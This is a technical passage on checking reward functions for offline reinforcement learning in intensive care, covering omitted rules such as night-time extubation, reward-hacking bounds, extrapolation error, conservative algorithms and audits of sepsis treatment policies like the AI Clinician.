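A language model first selects the most relevant measurements from a statistical summary of the records, and clinicians check its choices. The model then writes candidate rewards as code. Each candidate rates how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values, giving less credit to old measurements. The reward at each step is the change in this rating, minus a penalty for the treatment given.

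Before training anything, medR scores every candidate on the logged stays. Each of the three scores is a correlation between the total reward for a stay and something else about it:

- Survival: whether the patient survived, plus the share of time in which a standard organ failure score stayed near its value on admission.
- Data freshness, which the paper calls confidence: the average age of the measurements, with the sign reversed so that fresher data score higher.
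- Treatment efficiency, which the paper calls competence: the improvement towards healthy values, minus a charge for the dose.

It then discards any candidate if another is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. From the rest, it picks the one closest to the ideal combination of scores.

The three scores can rank rewards differently. For comparison with medR, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write a sepsis reward in a single attempt, without medR's instructions. GPT-5's reward scored higher than medR's on survival (0.73 versus 0.68) but lower on efficiency (0.50 versus 0.69), so a designer who checked only survival would have chosen GPT-5's.

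The 0.50 comes from stays that doctors managed, so it shows that GPT-5's reward tracks efficiency less closely in the records of those stays. It doesn't show what a policy trained on that reward would do. Xu and colleagues therefore go further than the score allows when they interpret it as a sign that such an agent pursues survival through inefficient or unsafe treatment.

Survival is also an imperfect guide to good decisions. As Xu and colleagues point out, a robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite the best care. A reward that measured only how ill patients were would correlate with survival but contain no useful information about treatment. Freshness may have a similar weakness, since doctors tend to test unstable patients more often. Under the survival score's formula, as printed in the paper, a patient whose organ failure score improves sharply loses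 the same credit as one whose score gets worse.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the rewards and estimated each policy's value with weighted importance sampling, the version of reweighting that divides by the sum of the weights. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they based all the estimates on a single reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had played no part in training.

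| Records | Doctors | medR with GPT-4 | Trained on survival or death alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.50 | −12.37 | −45.34 |
| Ventilation | −56.94 | −18.96 | −31.06 |
| Dialysis | −87.61 | −34.73 | −34.95 |

Grading every policy on a separate reward is better than grading each on the reward that trained it, but the table still measures success by a language model's standard of good treatment. If both models left out the same unwritten rule, a policy could break it without lowering its score. The dialysis results also don't distinguish medR from the much simpler reward, since the confidence interval for medR's −34.73 runs from −52.70 to −16.53.

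### Checks that use imagined trajectories

Logged stays test a reward only on situations that occurred. The comparison of a crash with a parked car, which needed no records, is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The table lists all eight with invented examples from ventilation. Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the top four as a fault in the reward and failure on the others as a warning.

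| Check | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | pays for lowering sedation instead of for recovery | fault |
| Preference order | scores a stay with a reintubation above a longer, uneventful one | fault |
| Risk tolerance | accepts a 25 percent risk of reintubation to save one day | fault |
| Loopholes | pays for keeping a stable patient on the ventilator | fault |
| Missing attributes | has no term for the hour of extubation | warning |
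| Redundant attributes | counts the days added by a reintubation in two penalties | warning |
| Trial-and-error design | has weights adjusted until one policy looked right | warning |
| Incomplete description | comes without a stated discount factor | warning |

The risk-tolerance check expresses reward weights as a level of risk, which a clinician can judge acceptable or not without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. It compares a certain outcome with a gamble and finds the odds at which the two score equally. If waiting one more day made success certain for the borderline ventilator patient, then with the reward of −1 per ventilator-day, extubating now would still score higher at any risk of failure below 25 percent. Adding a penalty of 10 for reintubation would lower that limit to about 7 percent.

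Designers usually discover loopholes by watching a trained policy, but Knox and colleagues also describe a way to test for one by comparing two trajectories. The reviewer takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the total rewards. A reviewer can also add the bad behaviour to an ordinary hospital record, for example by moving an extubation from 10 a.m. back to 2 a.m. and leaving everything else unchanged. At −1 per ventilator-day, the total rises by a third of a point, so the reward encourages extubating at night. Nobody knows how the patient would have coped with the earlier extubation, but the edited record still shows how the reward function scores it.

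These checks depend on someone thinking of the right example. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for checking driving rewards, and it considers checking by hand for unintended incentives impractical in such a complex domain. Incomplete documentation can also be an obstacle. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. A reviewer who has to guess the discount factor may rank trajectories differently from the designer.

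### Rules that nobody broke

The rule against extubating at night may be impossible to find without an edited record. Suppose a unit has always followed the rule. Let φ be the number of night-time extubations in a stay and w the missing penalty for each one. Adding the penalty changes a stay's total reward from G to G − wφ, but φ is zero in every record, so no total changes, however large w is.

The ranking therefore stays the same, and so do the coefficient and medR's three correlations. Any test that uses only the logged totals gives identical results for the reward with the rule and the reward without it. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would a perfect clinician ranking. The two rewards differ only on trajectories that the records don't contain, and a policy trained on the incomplete reward may produce those trajectories. The absence of night-time extubations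 is still a clue, and some methods infer constraints from what experts never do, but a ranking of the stays can't capture that absence.

The check is likely to miss the most important rules, because practitioners tend to follow those most strictly. It works better for rules they sometimes break, but only if the sample includes a violation. If doctors break a rule in 2 percent of stays, a random sample of 12 has only about a 22 percent chance of containing one. Reviewers can deliberately choose such stays, but only if they already suspect that the reward omits the rule.

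### Small errors on the records, large losses in use

Rare violations affect the reward's average error, but the effect can be too small to look important. Suppose that doctors extubate at night in one stay out of 1,000, and that the written reward omits the 10-point penalty each case should carry. The reward's average error over the records is then 0.01 points per stay, and a designer who could measure it would probably be satisfied.

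Suppose that a night-time extubation saves a quarter of a ventilator-day, worth 0.25 points. A policy that maximises the written reward will choose it for every patient. Under the intended objective, each patient gains 0.25 points and loses 10, so the policy's regret, meaning its shortfall against a policy that waits until morning, is 9.75 points per patient. A low average error on the records does not guarantee low regret, because if doctors broke the rule in one stay out of a million, the error would be 0.00001 and the regret would still be 9.75.

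A guarantee also has to take account of how far the new policy departs from the records. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a bound of this kind. It compares the reward's average error under the new policy with its average error under the policy that produced the records. The difference between the two is at most

√(H × C × V)

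H is the number of steps in a trajectory. V is the variance of the reward's error across the logged trajectories. C is a coverage coefficient, which grows as the new policy relies more on states and actions that are rare in those trajectories.

The example has one decision per patient, so H = 1, and V is about 0.1. The policy extubates at night 1,000 times as often as the doctors did, so C is 1,000 and the bound is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, almost exactly the true difference. For a policy that extubated at night twice as often as the doctors, C would be at most 2 and the bound about 0.45. If the doctors never extubated at night, V would be zero, but C would be infinite and there would be no bound.

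### Rewards that only correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise the same problem in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers usually imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and write a reward that suits it. They therefore call a written reward an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. In a hospital, the base policy would be the behaviour policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits.

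Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a policy for such a proxy and earning less true reward than the base policy. They tested the definition in five environments, including the traffic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy broke the correlation and lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulator, the true reward fell from −2,280 for a model of human driving to −57,380 for the trained policy. The trained cars stopped indefinitely on an on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary driving gave little indication of how poorly average speed would measure that behaviour.

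Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The χ² term measures how differently the new and base policies distribute their time over states and actions. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

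Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.125, so the theorem no longer rules out harm, though the policy may still be an improvement.

The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. When r = 1, the χ² term disappears and any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true reward, but this condition is still required. A ventilator reward without the night-time rule could match the intended objective perfectly on every record, and the theorem would still offer no guarantee for a policy that extubates at night. Calculating r is also difficult in practice because it requires the true reward. A clinician's ranking gives some indication of how well the rewards agree, but it can't replace r in the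 formula.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the theorem to design a penalty that keeps a policy close to the base policy during training. In the insulin simulator, the base policy's true reward was −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Training with a penalty on differences in both the states reached and the actions taken gave −47,600, better than the base policy. Penalizing differences in actions alone gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin at each step changes each action only slightly, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. These agents learned by trial in simulators, and Laidlaw and colleagues left offline learning to future work.

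## Training a test policy without hiding the reward's faults

Training a policy can sometimes reveal a missing rule that nobody broke in the past stays, which scoring those stays can't do. Training steers the policy towards actions that earn high reward, including ones that doctors avoid, so a reward without the night-time rule may produce a policy that extubates patients at 2 a.m. The designer can check for this without treating anyone, by looking at which actions the policy would choose in the recorded states. But those choices also depend on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms produce alarming policies even from sound rewards and others produce sensible policies even from badly wrong ones.

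### Fitted Q-iteration

Prasad and colleagues trained their 2017 ventilator policy with fitted Q-iteration, a standard batch algorithm. It estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then choosing the best actions from there on. The algorithm cuts the records into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Starting with all estimates at zero, it repeats three operations:

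1. For each recorded step, compute a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts the target from the state and action.
3. Use the model's predictions as the new estimates of Q.

In the first round the target is just the immediate reward, and each later round extends the target one step further into the future. Once the estimates settle, the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

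In a small example with the borderline ventilator patient, the reward is −1 per ventilator-day, −10 per reintubation and −100 for a death, with no discounting. Extubation fails 30 percent of the time today and 10 percent tomorrow, and doctors always extubate by tomorrow. They reintubate every patient whose extubation fails, and all of these patients survive. Reintubation reduces the total reward by 14 points in a single step, 10 for the event and 4 for the extra ventilator-days.

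| Round | Extubate today | Wait today | Extubate tomorrow | Reintubate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −14 |
| 2 | −4.2 | −1 | −1.4 | −14 |
| 3 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −14 |

In the first round, extubating today looks better because the estimates don't include what happens next. By the third round the estimates are correct, and waiting is better.

Training on real records takes many more rounds. Prasad and colleagues had about 1.5 million ten-minute steps from 1,800 admissions. In each round they fitted 50 randomised decision trees to a random tenth of the steps, and the estimates settled after roughly 60 rounds.

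### Actions missing from the records

In the example, no doctor left a patient off the ventilator after a failed extubation. The maximum in the target covers all available actions, so the regression model still has to supply a value for doing so. If it generalises from patients who were off the ventilator and doing well, that value may be close to 0. This is higher than −14, so a failed extubation appears to carry no penalty. Extubating today then scores about 0 and waiting scores −1, so the policy extubates every patient immediately.

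The reward is sound, but a designer who saw this policy might conclude that the reintubation penalty was too small. The policy's mistake began with an action missing from the records and spread to one that they cover well.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It can also arise when the records include an action but too few of its outcomes, or when the regression fits common steps at the expense of rare ones. The estimates can be too high or too low, but taking a maximum selects those that are too high. Suppose eight actions, the number in the 2017 ventilator study, are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will then be about 1.4 points too high on average.

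Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the task's standard reward. In one experiment, two agents with the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, all the data came from a trained expert. The learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task. Anyone who judged the reward by that agent's behaviour would have wrongly blamed the reward for the learner's failure.

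*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also found that, in several Atari games, existing algorithms trained on fixed data did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

### Keeping the policy near the records

Pessimistic algorithms prevent most of this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general form, in which the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is large where the data are thin. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this pessimism with learning by trial, where optimism about unfamiliar actions is useful because it encourages the agent to try them.

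Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, builds the penalty into the regression. An extra term lowers the estimates for actions that the current policy π favours and raises them for actions that the behaviour policy b took. If every state and action has its own estimate, the result is

Q(s, a) = target − α(π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

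where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy takes an action exactly as often as the doctors did, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. If the policy takes it more often, its estimate falls.

Suppose again that doctors extubate at night in one stay out of 1,000, and that the written reward wrongly gives this a 0.25-point advantage over waiting until morning. An unconstrained learner would extubate at night every time. With α = 0.01, a policy that chose evenly between the two would face a deduction of 0.01 × (0.5/0.001 − 1) = 4.99 points for extubating at night, far more than the 0.25 points it gains. The policy therefore shifts towards waiting, which shrinks the deduction, until the two options balance when it extubates at night about 2.6 percent of the time. At α = 1, they balance at 0.125 percent, close to the doctors' 0.1 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as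 a common range for α, but the effect of any setting depends on the scale of the rewards.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the actions over which it takes the maximum in each state. In its simplest form, it allows only actions that the records contain for that state. After a failed extubation, the only candidate is reintubation, so the value is −14 and the estimates are correct. When actions are continuous, such as drug doses, a second model trained on the records proposes plausible actions, which the algorithm can adjust before picking the one with the highest estimate. The policy imitates the doctors when there is only one unadjusted proposal, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the proposals become more numerous and the adjustments larger. In the robot experiments, this was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task.

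Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluate unrecorded actions during training. Their method replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. If doctors extubated half of the borderline patients today and made the other half wait, the recorded actions are worth −4.2 and −2.4. The ordinary average is −3.3, but the 0.9 expectile is 0.1 × (−4.2) + 0.9 × (−2.4) = −2.58, much closer to the better action's value. The policy then learns by copying the recorded actions, with more weight on those worth more than the expectile.

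None of these methods checks the reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about value models too simple to represent the true values. Such a model can be wrong even where data are plentiful, and pessimism doesn't help because the error doesn't show up as uncertainty. Pessimism doesn't help with a missing reward term either, because the written reward for a common action is known exactly, however poorly it reflects what the designer wants.

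### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much offline algorithms depend on the reward. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward, so that good behaviour scored badly. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms and scored them on the true reward.

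Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark. Its three simulated robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah") are supposed to run forward as fast as possible. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The table gives some results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm that judges a policy by an unfavourable value estimate consistent with the data. "Mixed" records come from several policies of varying skill.

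| Records | Average score in records | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker, mixed | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
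| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On 13 of the 15 datasets, ATAC trained on the negated reward scored higher than the average in the records. On the medium-skill hopper data, it scored higher when trained on the negated reward than on the true one.

Li and colleagues found similar results on 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. For each task they used 110 trajectories, most of them from a competent program with random noise added to its actions. On the peg-insertion task, a policy that copied the records succeeded 58 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 92 percent with its negative. But on a task that involved pushing an object, negating the reward reduced ATAC's success rate from 48 to 27 percent, which was still higher than the 19 percent achieved by copying.

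### Why wrong rewards worked

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with a bias in how people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to actions outside the records and to actions that lead there later, so it favors actions after which the records continue for a long time. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". In the hopper and walker simulators, a trajectory ends when the robot falls, so long trajectories tend to be good ones. A policy that avoids the end of the data therefore keeps the robot upright, whatever the reward is.

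The lengths of the runs support this explanation. In the medium-skill hopper data, the robot fell after 457 steps on average, but the policy ATAC trained on the negated reward kept it upright for 998 of a possible 1,000. In hopper data from random actions, the robot fell after only 22 steps, but the policy trained on the negated reward lasted 959. That policy scored only 30.5 because the robot stayed upright without running fast.

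The half-cheetah's trajectories always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. In this task, policies trained with wrong rewards mostly performed about as well as copying the records, or worse. The exception was the expert data, where nearly any policy that stays within the records is good.

Li and colleagues also proved a general version of the result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained Markov decision process in which each step outside the records has a cost of 1 and the limit on total cost is zero. If the records cover an optimal policy, and every policy that does well in this constrained problem also does well on the true reward, then training on the wrong reward succeeds because the records supply the constraint that the reward left out.

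In the Meta-World tasks, the bias came partly from a decision about how to record attempts. Li and colleagues marked success as a final state in which the robot could remain forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. They note that the original environment does not signal success this way, so its data would not generally have this bias. Someone preparing hospital records makes similar decisions about how to represent discharge, death and transfer.

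The results have other limits. Li and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and reward, using trial runs scored on the true reward, which a hospital can't do. All the datasets came from simulated robots. Less pessimistic algorithms were also less reliable. Conservative Q-learning, for example, scored 81.4 on the medium-skill walker data with the true reward but 2.0 with zero reward.

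That last comparison is misleading because, for the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues had also removed the steps in which the robot fell. When they removed those steps and kept the true reward, conservative Q-learning scored 2.1, so the missing steps alone could account for the collapse. ATAC's score hardly changed in the same test, falling from 86.8 to 86.4.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had also found that offline algorithms could learn well on D4RL's robot tasks with random or zero rewards.

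### How a hidden fault can return

Hospital records probably have a helpful bias too, because qualified doctors made the decisions. A pessimistic policy may therefore avoid extubating at night even though its reward favours doing so. The designer may then wrongly conclude from this sensible behaviour that the reward includes everything it should.

Broader data can weaken this protection, because the reward has more influence over what the policy chooses when the records allow many ways to continue. The mixed hopper records cover more kinds of behaviour than the medium-skill ones. ATAC scored higher on the mixed records than on the medium-skill ones with the true reward (101.5 compared with 84.8), but much lower with the negated reward (48.1 compared with 91.5). The mixed records were worse on average, but they evidently contained enough good behaviour for an algorithm with the right reward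 to find it.

The same could happen if a hospital adds records from a second hospital that has more staff at night. Suppose doctors extubated at night in 20 percent of the combined stays, and the state doesn't identify the hospital. With α = 0.01, even a policy that always extubated at night would lose only 0.01 × (1/0.2 − 1) = 0.04 points, less than the 0.25-point gain. The policy's rate of night-time extubation would rise from 2.6 to 100 percent, including at the first hospital, without any change to the reward or the algorithm.

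Further training while the policy is in use carries a similar risk. Kostrikov and colleagues recommend implicit Q-learning partly because it provides a good starting point for such training. New experience corrects extrapolation error but not an omission in the reward. Each night-time extubation earns the extra 0.25 points under the written reward, and any penalty for unfamiliar actions shrinks as examples accumulate.

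The data can also produce a bad policy even when the reward is correct. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic algorithm may reproduce social biases in the records and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not remove them. A designer's correction to the reward may therefore be right even if the policy stays the same.

### Comparing two learners

Unconstrained and conservative learners can mislead a designer in different ways, so the designer should train one of each on the same records, states, actions and reward. Fitted Q-iteration can serve as the unconstrained learner, and any of the three methods above as the conservative one. The designer then compares both policies with the doctors' decisions for patients left out of the training records.

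| Unconstrained learner | Conservative learner | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Close to practice | Close to practice | The reward gives little reason to depart from practice in these states |
| Departs | Close to practice | A faulty reward or extrapolation error |
| Departs | Departs in the same way | The reward favours the departure, and the records include similar decisions |
| Close to practice | Departs | Probably a training problem, such as poor settings |

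When both learners depart in the same way, a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause. The departure may still be an improvement that the designer wanted, or it may have another cause, such as information that doctors used but never charted. If the reward had no reintubation penalty, both learners would probably depart in the same way for the borderline patients.

When only the unconstrained learner departs from recorded practice, its value estimates may show whether the reward or estimation error is responsible. The example reward consists entirely of penalties, so no true value can exceed 0, and a positive estimate must be an error. Retraining with another regression model also helps, since estimates for actions missing from the records vary between models while the reward stays the same. In Prasad and colleagues' 2017 study, decision trees and a neural network were trained with the same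 reward and records. The trees matched the hospital's sedation level in 58 percent of steps and the network in only 28 percent, barely better than choosing among the four levels at random. On ventilation, the two agreed with the hospital about equally often. The reward can't explain the gap in sedation, which Prasad and colleagues thought might be due to overfitting.

The designer can also weaken the conservative learner's penalty in stages. In the night-time example, the policy extubates at night in 0.125 percent of cases at α = 1, 0.35 percent at α = 0.1, 2.6 percent at α = 0.01 and about 25 percent at α = 0.001. Because the records contain a few such extubations, a clinician can read those charts before the policy departs far from the recorded behavior. If the records contain none, the clinician can read an edited stay instead.

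The conservative learner may agree with the doctors because of the data rather than the reward. Li and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by also training offline algorithms on wrong rewards. A hospital can retrain the conservative learner with every reward set to zero and compare the two policies' actions, which doesn't require estimating either policy's value. If the actions are nearly the same, the written reward had little influence, and the first policy's good behaviour is not evidence that the reward is sound. With implicit Q-learning, a zero reward should give every recorded action equal weight, so the policy copies the doctors. On the medium-skill hopper data, implicit Q-learning scored 53.1 with a zero reward and 57.4 with the true reward, while direct copying scored 53.3.

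## Comparing the learned policy with recorded practice

For each recorded state, a program can compare the action a trained policy would choose with the one the doctor took. The comparison is limited because the doctors' treatment produced those states. If following the policy would have meant extubating a patient on Monday, Tuesday's decision about that patient would never have arisen.

### Frequencies and agreement

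The simplest check compares how often the policy and the doctors choose each action. Suppose the doctors kept 90 of 100 logged patients on the ventilator another day and extubated the other 10, while the policy would extubate all 100. The extubation rate is then 100 percent for the policy and 10 percent for the doctors. They agree only on the 10 patients the doctors extubated, so agreement is 10 percent.

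If every patient had a 10 percent chance of extubation under the doctors, each of the 10 matching patients gets an importance weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the other 90 get zero. The effective sample size is then (10 × 10)²/(10 × 10²), which is also 10. The learned policy's departure from the doctors' practice is obvious, but all the evidence about its effects comes from those 10 patients.

A policy can match the doctors' action frequencies and still make different decisions for individual patients. If the doctors extubated 10 patients and the policy extubated 10 others, the frequencies would match exactly, but the decisions would differ for 20 patients.

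Agreement over whole stays can be far lower. In a test set of 3,855 sepsis patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that the doctors' actions matched a learned policy throughout the stay for only 25 patients on average. Those stays lasted an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched their actions throughout the stay for only 167 patients.

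An agreement figure also needs a baseline, because retraining alone can change a policy's choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, trained a policy that treated each cluster as one state, and repeated this with four other random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first in only 26 percent of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 percent. If a policy disagrees with its own retrained copies about as often as it disagrees with the doctors, its disagreement with the doctors is weak evidence about the reward.

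### The AI Clinician

Much of the published evidence concerns a system for treating sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both.

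The system sorts patients into 750 states by clustering their measurements, and it recommends treatment every four hours. Each of the two treatments has five levels, zero and the four quartiles of the doses that doctors gave, so there are 25 combinations. The only reward comes at the end of the trajectory and is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. It has no term for blood pressure, excess fluid or sudden changes in dose. The developers left short-term goals out on purpose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, cites trials in which improving measures such as blood pressure had led to worse long-term survival.

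They also argued that the system avoids rare treatments, because in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of the doctors' decisions matched its recommendation. But 5 percent is a weak threshold, since choosing at random among the 25 options would match 4 percent of the time, and the other 237 states did not meet it.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from 20,090 intensive care admissions and examined the 100 states in which doctors most rarely took the recommended action. Doctors took it 1.5 percent of the time in these states, or about six times per state. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the nonzero range. The 100 states made up 26.2 percent of the recorded steps, so the policy departed from practice for more than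 a few unusual patients.

Other learned sepsis policies also treat more often than doctors do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a neural-network policy that recommended vasopressors 38 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for doctors. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither treatment about 25 percent of the time, and every learned policy chose this option less often.

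### Agreement within groups of patients

A learned policy can match doctors' decisions for most patients and still differ from them for almost every patient in one group. Suppose a ventilator policy matches doctors' decisions for 95 percent of 900 patients with a strong cough and for 5 percent of 100 patients with a weak one. Overall agreement is (855 + 5)/1,000 = 86 percent, even though the policy differs from the doctors for 95 of the 100 patients with a weak cough.

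Doctors treat most of the sickest sepsis patients aggressively, but Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for them, which makes little clinical sense.

Reviewers can also group decisions by a recorded variable that neither the reward nor the state includes, such as time of day. Suppose doctors extubate at 3 percent of daytime decision points and never at night, while the policy extubates at 4 percent in both periods. The daytime rates are close, but the night-time difference indicates a missing rule against extubating at night.

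The reviewer still has to think of separating night from day. Gottesman and colleagues suggest looking for the features that best predict a difference between the recommendation and the doctor's action. A simple classifier could do this for the ventilator policy and might pick out the hour of the day even if nobody had thought to check it. Among hundreds of features, some patterns will be accidental, so the reviewer should check them on patients whose data were not used to train the classifier.

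### Abrupt changes in dose

A sequence of recommendations can be dangerous even when each one looks reasonable. Doctors change vasopressor doses gradually because a sudden drop can cause very low blood pressure, and a sudden rise can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so the body has little time to adjust. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that the AI Clinician might recommend sudden changes because it ignores the patient's earlier states.

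Jia and colleagues tested their own policy for large changes in vasopressor dose between steps. The typical doses at its five vasopressor levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. For each of 2,160 test patients, they found the largest dose change between consecutive steps, then counted the patients with a jump between the lowest and highest levels.

| Decisions | Patients with a jump of 0.786 | Share |
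|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 | 2.6% |
| Learned policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 7.9% |

The reward covered organ failure, lactate and survival, but not changes in dose, so it omitted the constraint that doses should change gradually. Jia and colleagues produced the modified policy by including the change from the previous dose in the state and penalising the largest jumps during training. The modified policy still made such jumps for three times as many patients as the doctors did.

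Counting disagreements by dose level would have understated the problem. A move from the fourth level to the fifth adds 0.516, nearly twice as much as a move from the first to the fourth. A reviewer should therefore measure changes in the drug's units. The same test works for any treatment that doctors adjust in small steps, such as airway pressure on a ventilator.

### Counting hazardous decisions

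If experts can describe a dangerous decision precisely, a program can count how often doctors and the policy make it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The table gives mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

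| Hazard | Situation | Dangerous choice | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
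| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. They subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, and trained a new policy. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy's behaviour. Across 984,269 decision points, the totals were:

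| Decisions | Hazardous choices | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The doctors' counts for the four hazards add up to more than 21,489 because one decision can meet two definitions. The percentages look small partly because at least 84 percent of the decision points involved none of the four situations. Where a hazard was possible, doctors made a dangerous choice about 14 percent of the time.

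The original policy made about 7 percent fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, and the retrained one made about 12 percent fewer. The original policy's advantage was statistically significant for every hazard except C. However, the test probably overstated the certainty, because it treated decision points as independent even though successive decisions about one patient are related.

Retraining itself removed only 1,150 hazardous choices, or about 6 percent of the original policy's total. A penalty discourages a choice but, unlike a hard limit, leaves it available. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest this may have been a response to untreated low blood pressure.

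The definitions may also be too broad. When doctors make a supposedly dangerous choice in more than half of the relevant situations, some of them probably have a good reason. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, and suggested that doctors might have tolerated it when patients were otherwise fairly well. The records probably also included some dying patients whom doctors had stopped treating actively. For hazard B, some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. A lower count is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that patients would be safer, and the audit did not examine patients' outcomes after each kind of decision.

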